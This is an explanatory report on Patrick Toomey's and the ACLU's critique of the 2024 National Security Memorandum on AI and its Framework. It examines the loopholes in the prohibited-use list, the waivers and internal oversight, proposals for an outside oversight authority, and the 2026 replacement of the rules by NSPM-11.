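# Patrick Toomey's critique of the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

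## What were the 2024 rules, and what did Toomey say about them?

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued two documents with the first government-wide rules on how American military, intelligence and other security agencies could use artificial intelligence (AI). The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25, sets the policy. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contains the detailed requirements for agencies.

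The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected the same day through Patrick Toomey, a lawyer and deputy director of its National Security Project. He argued that the rules let agencies police themselves, left the public largely uninformed, and gave people harmed by AI neither notice nor a remedy. President Donald Trump rescinded the rules in June 2026, about nineteen months after Biden issued them.

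### Two tracks for federal AI

Biden began treating national security separately a year earlier, in his general order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He assigned the rules for most federal uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. OMB published its rules, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. They exempted "national security systems", a statutory term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military or related purposes. Biden had ordered a separate memorandum for those systems in section 4.8 of the executive order, and NSM-25 was the result.

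The ACLU objected to this arrangement from the start. In its statement on M-24-10, it welcomed the broad range of AI uses that OMB presumed to affect people's rights and safety, but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections.

The second track got its own rules in October 2024. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote that agencies had until then worked under a "fragmented patchwork" of procedures. Her comment appeared in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Under the new rules, every federal use of AI fell under either M-24-10 (or its replacement) or the Framework.

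Which of the two applied depended far more on the system than on the agency. The Framework covered AI that an agency used as a component of a national security system, so a department that did both national security and other work, such as Homeland Security, could have some AI under each set of rules. Faiza Patel, who directs the liberty and national security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote in the Just Security collection that the public did not know which programs fell under which rules. That made it hard even to begin judging the safeguards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, cited the border as one place where national security and domestic uses had always blurred. Many of the programs that worried Toomey operate there or in immigration offices.

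### What the memorandum and the Framework were for

Safeguards made up the smaller part of the memorandum. The White House's three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to put powerful AI to work for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build a stable international framework for governing the technology. Much of the memorandum therefore dealt with industrial and security policy. Biden told departments to use all available legal authority to bring skilled AI workers into the country. He also told officials to streamline permits for the power plants and transmission lines that computing centers need, and to protect American developers from foreign espionage. The government's AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A working group was to simplify AI purchases for defense and intelligence.

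Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the speech introducing the memorandum that the United States had to deploy AI in national security faster than its rivals did. He argued that rules would help because "uncertainty breeds caution", a remark Liang (2024) reported for the Arms Control Association in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. On this view, an official who knows what is allowed will adopt a new tool sooner than one who has to guess. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the people who wrote the safeguards also wanted them to speed up adoption, and knowing this makes Toomey's complaints easier to follow.

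The part that concerned him was section 4.2, on governance and risk. There the White House ordered the Framework as a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10, to be as consistent with OMB's rules as was feasible and appropriate. The Framework had four pillars:

- Pillar I listed prohibited uses of AI and defined "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety.
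- Pillar II set minimum practices for high-impact AI, among them risk assessments, realistic testing, monitoring and human oversight, and allowed waivers from them.
- Pillar III dealt with keeping track of AI, through inventories of high-impact systems, data management, and measures for oversight and transparency.
- Pillar IV covered training for the people who use AI and accountability for how they use it.

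Agencies could use high-impact AI if they followed the minimum practices, which they had 180 days to put in place. The White House presumed a use to be high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities. These included tracking people in real time using only biometrics for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat, and determining a person's immigration classification. The presumption also covered uses OMB had listed in its own rules, such as facial recognition and social media monitoring, when they took place inside the United States, affected U.S. persons or bore on immigration.

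### Toomey's work before the memorandum

Toomey came to AI from surveillance law. According to his staff page in ACLU (2025), he has litigated against the intelligence agencies' sweeping surveillance programs and represented Asian American scientists whom the government had wrongly investigated and prosecuted. In 2014 and 2015 he wrote for the ACLU about its suit over the National Security Agency (NSA) tapping the internet backbone, and about defendants' challenges to warrantless wiretapping. He repeatedly discussed whether people ever learn that the government has used secret surveillance against them. His later insistence on notice for people affected by AI seems to continue that work.

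He still holds the same post. A 2026 ACLU press release, on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, names him as deputy director. He was also among the lawyers on the friend-of-the-court brief that the ACLU and CDT (2026) submitted in that dispute in March. (CDT is the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.)

Toomey gave his fullest early account of the problem on 6 December 2023, at a Senate forum on AI and national security. Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, objected to what he called a "two-tiered approach", which set firm safeguards for most agencies but gave sweeping exemptions to defense, intelligence and national security systems, with a policy to follow later. He argued that the agencies that had moved fastest to adopt AI would be the last to get rules for it. He pointed to the exemptions in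 Executive Order 14110, OMB's draft rules and the Advancing American AI Act.

One of Toomey's four main examples was the Automated Targeting System, run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It combines secret rules with biographical and other data to assess whether a traveler poses a threat. Its assessments can lead to long detentions at the border, intrusive searches and unexplained visa denials. Related programs use it to vet people who apply for immigration benefits and to find cases for stripping citizenship. Toomey wrote that the government had published nothing on how the system makes its predictions and no data on their accuracy, and that it did not notify the people affected. He also feared that the system drew on terrorism watchlists, some of which consist disproportionately of Muslims, and so carried old biases into new decisions.

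DHS also bought commercial tools that vendors claim can detect the "sentiment" of social media posts, flag "derogatory" information and give people risk scores. It used at least some of these tools to screen U.S. citizens and permanent residents as well as refugees and asylum seekers. Toomey could cite the government's own reviews, which had found little evidence that the department's social media surveillance worked.

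The evidence for the other two examples is thinner or less direct. The NSA said it had long used AI, but Toomey could say only that it "may" use AI to help choose surveillance targets and to process intercepted calls and text. Inspectors general had begun a review of the agency's use of AI in 2021, and he asked for a declassified version. On facial recognition, ACLU litigation had produced documents about Janus, an intelligence research program that aimed to recognize faces among "millions of subjects" and from more than half a mile away. But the harms he cited came from ordinary policing, where mistaken matches had led to the false arrest of Black people. He inferred that national security agencies would probably have similar trouble, which is a fair inference about the technology but weaker evidence of what those agencies had done. Toomey acknowledged that he was working from limited public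 information, and the secrecy was part of his complaint.

He added that human review would not necessarily catch the errors, because people tend to trust a machine's output even when there is credible evidence against it.

In December 2023, Toomey wanted national security agencies to follow protections equivalent to other agencies' wherever possible, and to depart from them only for specific uses, where security strictly required it and under robust oversight. He suggested that the president extend OMB's draft rules to these agencies, and that Congress legislate if the president did not. He did not ask for a general ban on AI in national security.

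Two weeks later he and Patel published the article "National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations", which is listed on Just Security's *Patrick C. Toomey* page. In April 2024 they published a piece on transparency and another proposing an existing oversight board as a model for overseeing AI.

In July 2024, while the White House was still drafting the memorandum, twelve organizations and three individuals wrote to Sullivan and another White House official in a letter that the Brennan Center published. The signatories included the ACLU, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They asked for clear governance and oversight, including public disclosure of which systems the memorandum covered and regular reports to Congress. Agencies, they wrote, should not be allowed to "grade [their] own homework". They also asked the administration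 to use M-24-10 as the baseline for testing, assessment and procurement, to commit to existing domestic and international law, and to ban or heavily restrict the most dangerous uses, including mass surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing and immigration enforcement.

The groups that signed the letter got much of what they wanted on the second request. Patel, whose organization was one of them, found in October that the safeguards for high-impact AI broadly resembled OMB's. She welcomed one addition, a duty to assess the quality of the data behind an AI tool and its fitness for the purpose. Most of the disappointment concerned the letter's other requests.

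### The response of October 2024

The ACLU issued a press release the day the memorandum came out, listed in its *Press Releases* (2024) under a headline saying that the new rules "Lack Key Protections". In the passage Liang quoted, the ACLU found "few substantive safeguards" on a wide range of AI-driven activities and objected that agencies would largely decide for themselves how to reduce the risks. In an Associated Press article the same day, *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*, Klepper (2024) reported the ACLU's phrase that agencies would "police themselves" and quoted Toomey as saying that the policy did "not go nearly far enough".

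Toomey also told the Associated Press that if building national security AI was an urgent priority, adopting safeguards for rights and privacy was "just as urgent". He had made the same point in almost the same words in an earlier article about an ACLU request for intelligence agencies' records on AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology shared the ACLU's main objection that the memorandum relied too much on agencies to police themselves, according to Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*.

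Toomey's contribution to the Just Security collection, published shortly afterward, is longer and more balanced than the quotations in the press. Before he criticized the policy, he listed its strengths. The policy required agencies to track their AI systems better and to assess them for risks and bias. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who manages its use of AI, and update its internal guidance on testing and deployment. He called these "commonsense measures". He also credited the policy with prohibiting some dangerous uses, such as letting AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status or using it to unlawfully burden free speech.

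Toomey argued that the prohibitions were narrow and weakened by qualifications. He said agencies would decide in private how to manage the risks of their own systems, with little independent oversight. He also said the transparency measures were few and ignored much of what the country had learned from the secret growth of surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Unlike OMB's rules for other federal AI, he said, the memorandum did not address notice and redress for individuals, so people harmed by these systems would have "virtually no information and little recourse".

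## How firmly did the rules bind the agencies?

The Framework's list of prohibited uses has nine entries, few enough to check Toomey's complaint against each one. The list opens with a condition that applies to all nine, which is that agencies may not use AI "with the intent or purpose to" do what the entry describes. It therefore doesn't cover a system that produces a forbidden result unintentionally. Each entry also has its own limits, shown here from the White House's text.

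| Prohibited use of AI | Words that limit the ban | What an agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising their rights | "based solely on" | Track them if it had some other reason as well |
| Suppressing or burdening free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Burden speech in ways the law allows |
| Disadvantaging people by race, religion, sex or similar traits | "unlawfully" | Treat groups differently where the law allows it |
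| Inferring a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Infer emotions for a reason it could justify |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, political identity or similar traits from biometrics | "relying solely on" | Combine a face scan with other data |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | "without" rigorous testing and trained oversight | Use AI estimates that meet both conditions |
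| Deciding a person's immigration classification | "final determination" | Let AI score or recommend, and have an official decide |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" | Issue them with a warning |
| Removing the human from decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | actions "critical to" the president's decision | Automate steps that are not critical |

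The word "unlawfully" weakens the ban most, because a ban on unlawful conduct forbids only what the law already forbade and leaves every gap in that law open. Toomey and Ashley Gorski, another ACLU lawyer, described a large gap in a Guardian article, *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* (2026). Federal agencies take the position that they may buy Americans' location histories and web-browsing records and search them without a court order. If they are right, an agency that runs AI over the purchased data has not broken the law, and the ban on unlawfully burdening speech does little to protect the people whose data it bought.

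The exception for reading emotions could also cover more than the one example the White House gave, supporting the health of government personnel who consent. The words "such as" come before that example, so other lawful and justified reasons could qualify. Toomey had told senators in 2023 that tools claiming to read a person's emotional state, or the level of threat that person poses in a crowd, had serious error rates. An agency that wanted such a tool for screening travelers would presumably have cited security as its justified reason.

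In immigration cases, AI could do all the work up to the decision itself. An official who approved a machine's recommendation after reading it for a minute would have complied with the ban, and Toomey had already warned that people tend to trust such recommendations too much.

Some of the bans were firmer. The nuclear ban applied whether or not the conduct was lawful, and the two conditions on casualty estimates were specific. Agencies could waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI, but the Framework gave them no power to waive a prohibition. Department heads could also prohibit additional uses.

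### Tracking a protester

An agency might use AI to track a woman who organizes demonstrations outside an immigration detention center by identifying her face in video, matching her phone's location history to her social media posts and listing the people she meets. If its only reason is that she organizes protests, the first ban in the table applies and the tracking has to stop.

Now suppose an analyst adds a note to her file that someone at the last demonstration may have had links to a group of security concern. The tracking is no longer based "solely" on her protests, so the ban no longer applies, even though the AI is doing exactly what it did before. The Framework set no standard for this second reason. It did not have to be strong or recent, or even concern her conduct. The Constitution and other laws would still protect her, but they already did before the Framework existed.

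Some qualifier was probably necessary. If a man announces at a rally that he plans to attack a building, his speech is part of the evidence against him, and a ban on tracking people based even partly on their speech would protect him too. But the White House could have required a documented reason that would justify the tracking on its own. It could also have barred tracking for which protest was the "principal basis," a phrase from its own definition of high-impact AI.

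Toomey argued from experience with earlier rules that agencies would exploit the word "solely". In the Just Security collection, he wrote that the FBI and DHS had long got around similar restrictions by citing an additional basis or purpose, "however vague or unfounded". He gave no individual cases there. Patel made the same point but gave more detail on DHS, listing racial and religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. Her examples make the worry credible for DHS, but for the FBI the two offered only Toomey's general statement.

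Gorski and Toomey wrote in March 2026 that federal agents had in recent months collected license plate data and faceprints from some of the people who protested against them or documented their activities in public. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, written for the ACLU of Massachusetts, Epstein (2026) wrote that precise location data had made it easy for federal agents to track people at protests. The Framework was still in force at the time. Neither article explains what reasons the agents recorded, or whether their tools belonged to a national security system and so came under the Framework. The articles show that agencies had the means to monitor protesters and an interest in doing so, but not that anyone relied on the word "solely".

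### The practices for high-impact AI

Besides the ban, the rules for high-impact uses would have been relevant to the protester's case. The White House presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including social media monitoring and facial recognition inside the United States, and classifying a person as a security threat. The agency could keep tracking her if it followed the minimum practices for those uses.

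This second tier was much broader than the list of bans. The presumption applied where AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome of a listed activity, so an agency could not escape by pointing to one more factor. Besides the surveillance, watchlist and immigration uses, the list included:

- work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon;
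- malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behavior, uncontrolled spread or physical damage to critical infrastructure;
- finished intelligence analysis that AI alone produces and disseminates.

The list was not exhaustive, and agencies had to check every existing or planned use against the general definition. The uses borrowed from OMB carried conditions that could exclude social media monitoring of foreigners abroad from that part of the list. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

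An agency with a high-impact system had to begin with a written risk and impact assessment. The agency had to identify the system's purpose and expected benefit, and was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and to document how the system might fail. As far as practicable, it had to assess where the system's data came from, whether they suited the task and covered the situations the system would meet, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If it could not see a vendor's training data, it had to get a sufficient description of them.

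The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting. It "should not use" a system that did not perform as intended or whose risks it could not sufficiently reduce. Officials had to check for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups where relevant. They also had to train operators in the system's limits and likely failures, and guard against the overreliance on machines that Toomey had described. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and have people review it periodically.

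Under the most demanding provision, an agency should not use an AI system if its benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks".

If the Framework covered the social media tools that DHS bought, an honest assessment under this rule should have stopped DHS from using them, or at least made it look for better evidence. Toomey's 2023 statement cited a 2021 notice from OMB's regulatory office for the finding that DHS had not "adequately demonstrated the practical utility" of collecting social media data. He also cited a report that such data had not helped to screen visa applicants for terrorism. DHS would therefore have had little evidence of benefit to weigh against the risks, which were misread posts in thousands of languages, the chilling of lawful speech, and errors that would fall most heavily on religious and racial minorities.

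However, the agency did the weighing itself, and the wording left it discretion. "Unmitigated" most naturally refers to the risks that remain once safeguards are in place, so an agency that was very confident in its safeguards could discount most of the risk before the weighing began. The rule also uses "should", and several other practices apply only "to the extent practicable" or "as appropriate". Even so, the ACLU's phrase "few substantive safeguards" describes the bans better than it describes these practices, which called for evidence that, Toomey had complained, nobody could produce.

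### Too weak or too strict?

Venkatasubramanian judged the same qualifiers less harshly than Toomey did. He had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles that also contained a national security exception, so he did not expect much. On whether the memorandum placed meaningful limits on security agencies, his answer was "kind of, maybe". He thought the Framework was more promising, and was encouraged that the government had a list of prohibited uses at all and that emotion detection was on it. He concluded that the two documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than the administration was strictly required to go. But he also said it was too early to know whether the exceptions would be rare edge cases or enormous holes.

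That is a reasonable defense of the administration's effort, and Toomey himself had praised parts of the policy. But it does not answer his point about the protester, because even if the administration did more than it had to, an agency could still avoid the ban by writing one sentence in a file.

Brandon Pugh, then a policy director at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the rules might restrict agencies too much. He warned that competitors such as China would not respect American limits. He wanted officials to review the prohibited and high-impact categories at the outset and continually afterward, to keep them from "unduly" limiting useful security applications of AI, whose advantages nobody could yet fully judge. He did not name a use that the Framework wrongly blocked, and the bans were so narrow that examples would be hard to find. His concern is stronger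 when applied to the minimum practices, since assessments and tests take staff and time.

### Legal force

Under a footnote on its first page, the Framework did not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that a person could enforce against the government. If DHS had skipped its risk assessment and then wrongly flagged a traveler, she could not have sued over the missing assessment and would have needed a claim under the Constitution or a statute. Presidents routinely put this disclaimer in their directives. Officials must still follow the president's instructions, but the disclaimer leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

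The rules were also easy to change. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of second-ranking officials from the main security departments, could update the Framework at a meeting. Venkatasubramanian and Pugh noted that the White House had put the detailed rules in a separate document so that officials could revise them more easily. Venkatasubramanian considered this good policy for a fast-moving technology. But a later committee could have used the same procedure to loosen the rules, and a new president could discard them. Patel called the second possibility the "elephant in the room" in October 2024, days before the presidential election, and Pugh pointed out that Republicans were already calling for repeals.

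A statute would have been harder to undo, and Congress could have given people a right to sue under it. In 2023 Toomey had asked for a statute only "if necessary", though he had already seen what weaker measures produced. The intelligence agencies had six high-level ethical principles, including transparency, but he said the public had seen little evidence of it. The Pentagon had a toolkit for responsible AI that its staff did not have to use. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser to the National Security Council, had also argued for a statute on high-risk national security AI.

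By March 2026 Toomey no longer treated legislation as a fallback. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the government insisted on using AI for any "lawful" purpose. Gorski and Toomey replied that the executive branch "often secretly decides" what is lawful, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also distrusted company contracts, which the parties can change secretly at any time. They asked Congress to set basic limits on the government's use of new AI tools and to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

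Legislation would address the weakness of the word "unlawfully" better than any redrafting of the Framework, because it would change what the law forbids. But it would be hard to pass. Gorski and Toomey acknowledged that bipartisan coalitions had long criticized warrantless purchases and had so far failed to end them. Congress had also exempted defense and intelligence agencies from its own Advancing American AI Act.

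### The rescission and NSPM-11

The deadline for the minimum practices was 22 April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term. It is unclear how many agencies met it, and the Framework did not require them to certify publicly that they had.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance plainly includes the Framework, which the White House had issued under NSM-25, though NSPM-11 does not name it. It is less clear whether it also includes the internal rules that each agency wrote to carry out the Framework.

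Trump's stated reasons were that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", slowed the adoption of AI and let the government become dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates", but did not identify any. This may refer to the Framework's instruction that Chief AI Officers should promote equity and inclusion in AI governance. The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis, since the minimum practices did create work. The complaint about vendors has no obvious basis in the Framework, which did not favor any supplier.

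*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) described the change as a move from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". That makes the old policy sound more cautious than it was, since much of NSM-25 was about adopting AI quickly. But the rules on use did change a great deal. NSPM-11 replaced nine prohibitions with a paragraph headed "Accountability", which bars security agencies from developing or using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It also requires their use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring this.

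The paragraph contains no specific rule on emotion detection, inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometrics, immigration decisions, casualty estimates or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing, but mainly to check that systems are secure, reliable, available and able to work with others. There is no list of high-impact uses and no rule for weighing benefits against risks.

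The protester has lost even the weak protection she had. The Framework barred an agency from tracking her only because she protested, even if its lawyers thought the tracking was legal. Under NSPM-11, the test is whether the surveillance is lawful and authorized. The clause on free speech may not help her, because tracking someone is not censorship in the ordinary sense.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the July 2024 letter asking for stronger rules, criticized the replacement memorandum, NSPM-11, on 9 June. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC called its language on rights "lip service" because it gave agencies little guidance on how to protect them. EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when noncitizens in the United States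 have constitutional rights too. The memorandum also contains a general reference to civil liberties and the Constitution that has no citizenship limit. Still, many of the people in Toomey's examples were immigrants, asylum seekers and foreign travelers, and the wording gives officials little reason to consider them. By contrast, Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed NSPM-11 on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a modernization of defense and intelligence institutions.

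Toomey and the ACLU do not appear to have published a response to NSPM-11 itself. That week, on 10 June, the ACLU's senior policy counsel did describe the government's surveillance programs at a shadow hearing on the subject (Hamadanchy 2026, *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*).

Some of the old safeguards could return. Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy for governing AI in these systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's current rules for other agencies. It and a classified annex were due on 3 September 2026. No public announcement of the policy seems to have appeared by early December.

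Congress has meanwhile made some progress on weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June. The draft would categorically ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon keeps records of how such systems select targets. These rules would have the force of statute if Congress passed them. The draft keeps a loose phrase from existing Pentagon policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but spells out some of what it requires. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance, the subject of most of Toomey's work, than the other bills Democratic senators had proposed.

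## Who would check the agencies?

The minimum practices for high-impact AI left much to judgment, so their value depended on who made the decisions. In the Just Security collection, Toomey called self-policing "a recipe for dangerous technologies to proliferate in secret". The procedures for waivers and reviews show to what extent he was right.

### One waiver from start to finish

Suppose a border agency has bought a model that flags travelers as possible security threats. The Framework requires the agency to check whether the model is much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The check will take six months, but the agency wants to start using the model before the summer.

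The agency's Chief AI Officer could waive the check. The officer had to assess the risks of this particular system in its setting, and then find in writing that carrying out the check would have one of these effects, which the White House listed:

- It would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety.
- It would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- It would do "exceptionally grave damage to national security".

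The bar for the last of these is high, because the government uses the same phrase to define top secret information. The border agency would more likely rely on the second. The Framework did not define "unacceptable" or "critical", and a six-month delay at a busy border could plausibly count as both.

Before signing, the officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". Because of the "or", talking to the agency's lawyers might have been enough. The officer did not need the agreement of anyone they consulted.

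The officer then had to tell the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, giving the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence. None of them had to approve it. They could presumably have pressed the officer to revoke it, but the Framework set out no procedure for that. The waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it any number of times. The officer reviewing it, normally the same one who had granted it, had to do so every year, and sooner if conditions changed significantly.

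Some of these steps would have restrained a careless agency. The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers, so the manager of the border program could not excuse the program's own model. The officer also had to keep a central record of waivers and report the reasons for each to the White House within three days. But Deeks, the former National Security Council lawyer, had asked for "a high bar" for waivers, and allowing them when a requirement would impede operations did not set one. In Rosen's reading, the executive branch "is not tying its hands".

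### The reviewers inside the agency

Besides running its own tests, the agency had to arrange, "to the extent practicable", for an "independent reviewing authority not directly involved in the system's development" to evaluate the model before the agency used it. The White House's first example of such an authority was the Chief AI Officer. A reviewer could be independent in this sense and still work for the agency that wanted to use the system.

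The evaluation went to the agency's AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials. The Chief AI Officer chaired it or chose the chair. Its members represented privacy and civil liberties, information technology, cybersecurity, data, acquisition, budget, law and the part of the agency that would use the AI. The board had to meet "as frequently as necessary" to check that AI was performing as intended, but it did not have to approve a system before the agency used it. An agency could use an existing committee as its board.

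One person could therefore evaluate the border model, present the evaluation to a board that he or she chaired, and waive a practice that the model would not have met. The job also included removing barriers to the responsible use of AI and promoting its benefits within the agency and to the public. This combination of duties is better evidence of self-policing than anything Toomey cited from the text in October 2024.

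Privacy and civil liberties officers were more independent of the program. Each agency head had to name officials to oversee AI who reported directly to the head or the principal deputy rather than to the Chief AI Officer. Department heads had to make sure these officials had enough information, expertise and money. However, the White House said only that their main tasks, such as assessing incidents of misuse and making sure the agency could investigate complaints, "should be considered". It gave them no power to halt a system or block a waiver.

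Patel doubted that such officials could do the job. She wrote that DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and its Privacy Office had consistently failed to check abuses because they had weak authority and lacked support from leaders. She would have liked the memorandum to assign some of the agencies' new technical staff to oversight. In April 2024, she and Toomey had argued more broadly in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* that agencies often capture or sideline their civil liberties offices, and that "determined agency lawyers" may interpret safeguards away. They wrote that internal oversight had repeatedly fallen short in surveillance, watchlists, travel vetting and the detection of "insider threats," but they did not work through a case from any of these areas.

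### How far the reviews reached

Everyone required to take part in these reviews worked for the executive branch. The person furthest removed from the agencies was the national security adviser, whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. Sullivan, who held the post in 2024, had presented the rules partly as a way to speed up AI adoption.

Deeks pointed out that the memorandum required several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress. She describes AI inside secret operations as a "double black box" because outsiders can't see into either the algorithm or the operation. She argued that an agency working in secret should have to justify its decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray".

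Her point about Congress needs a small qualification, because the Framework told privacy officers to describe every waiver in the annual reports that a 2007 law requires them to send to congressional committees. Congress would therefore have learned something about the border agency's waiver, though perhaps many months after the model went into use.

Deeks, who did not insist on reviewers from outside the executive branch, suggested that high-impact uses should generally go through a process led by the National Security Council, like those that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. Lawyers from the State or Justice Department could then have asked the border agency why it was skipping the accuracy check. The White House instead left each agency to assess its own systems. Rosen wanted more independent review than Deeks did, and regretted the absence of "a mandatory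 external oversight board". Without one, she wrote, the intelligence agencies would be grading their own homework.

The Framework left existing oversight powers in place. Courts, the congressional intelligence committees and inspectors general could still look into an AI system, as could the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel noted that the board was already examining national security AI within its remit. Toomey complained that neither the memorandum nor the Framework mentioned the board, so no agency had to bring it a waiver or an evaluation.

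### The case for internal control

One good reason to have insiders do some of this work is speed. If analysts need a new translation model during a hostage crisis, a Chief AI Officer can waive a practice that afternoon, while an outside board might take weeks to assemble. That supports letting the officer act first, but it is a poor reason to let the same officer renew the waiver a year later without outside review.

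Secrecy may justify keeping classified files from the public, but it hardly justifies keeping them from PCLOB, whose members have clearances. Although each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, the board already had access to classified documents and agency staff. Patel and Toomey noted that the board had not described any problems with access in its reports.

Insiders also learn about a system earlier. A privacy officer can sit in on design meetings and read test results, and may catch a flaw before any traveler is stopped. An outside board is likely to get involved after the system is in use. Patel and Toomey accepted much of this, but they argued that internal oversight was inadequate on its own and wanted privacy officers to help an outside body decide where to look.

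The people who run the systems can see errors that no board does, such as a model that flags the same harmless families at the border every month. The Framework required agencies to protect operators who reported unsafe or prohibited uses, and to update their whistleblower procedures so that anyone using AI for military or intelligence purposes could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety. Deeks listed the memorandum's attention to whistleblowing among its valuable parts. Rosen found it encouraging but "hardly a substitute for proper oversight". Operators couldn't report the results of tests that hadn't been run, and under the Framework their reports went to "relevant oversight officials", who would often belong to the same agency.

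### An outside authority

Six months before the Framework came out, Patel and Toomey had asked Congress either to expand PCLOB or to create a new body modeled on it, which they called an AI oversight authority. The table shows what they would have changed.

| | PCLOB in April 2024 | The proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Counterterrorism programs other than covert operations | All AI in national security systems |
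| Civil rights | Little attention in public reports to effects on racial or minority groups | An explicit duty to protect civil rights |
| Members | Five, of whom only the chair worked full-time | All full-time, with expertise in machine learning among the qualifications |
| Staff | 25 at the end of 2023, one of them identified as a technologist | Enough full-time staff to audit AI, with competitive pay, and a committee of outside experts |
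| Access | Agency documents and personnel, including classified material | The same, plus underlying data, tests and models, and notice of every existing or planned system |
| Declassification | Public reports as far as secrecy rules allowed | A duty to seek declassification and to challenge excessive secrecy |

The wider scope was meant to cover cases that a focus on counterterrorism might leave out, such as the targeting of racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, and counterintelligence programs aimed at Chinese Americans.

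The authority would review a system from the decision to deploy it through any later changes, and would see the agency's own impact assessments and audits. If the need for the system did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the authority could recommend that the agency stop using it. The White House later used much the same test in the Framework but left agencies to apply it to themselves. In the border example, the authority's staff could have examined the model, run the missing accuracy check and published an unclassified account of the result.

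The agency could then have ignored the recommendation, because the authority would have had no power to enforce it. Patel and Toomey were counting on publicity and pressure from Congress. PCLOB's record gave them some grounds for this. They credited its reports on the NSA's bulk collection of call records, and on warrantless surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, with informing the public and contributing to reform debates. A later friend-of-the-court brief supporting the board's independence, which the Brennan Center posted, similarly called the board "indispensable" to congressional oversight of surveillance.

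Patel and Toomey acknowledged PCLOB's failings. They mentioned criticism of its "weak" report on Executive Order 12333, which governs much foreign surveillance, and a board member's complaint that it had failed to seek declassification of a report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool. Vacancies had often left the board unable to operate, only one member had ever served a full six-year term, and most had stayed about three years. Patel and Toomey thought that part-time work, paid by the day, might explain some of the turnover.

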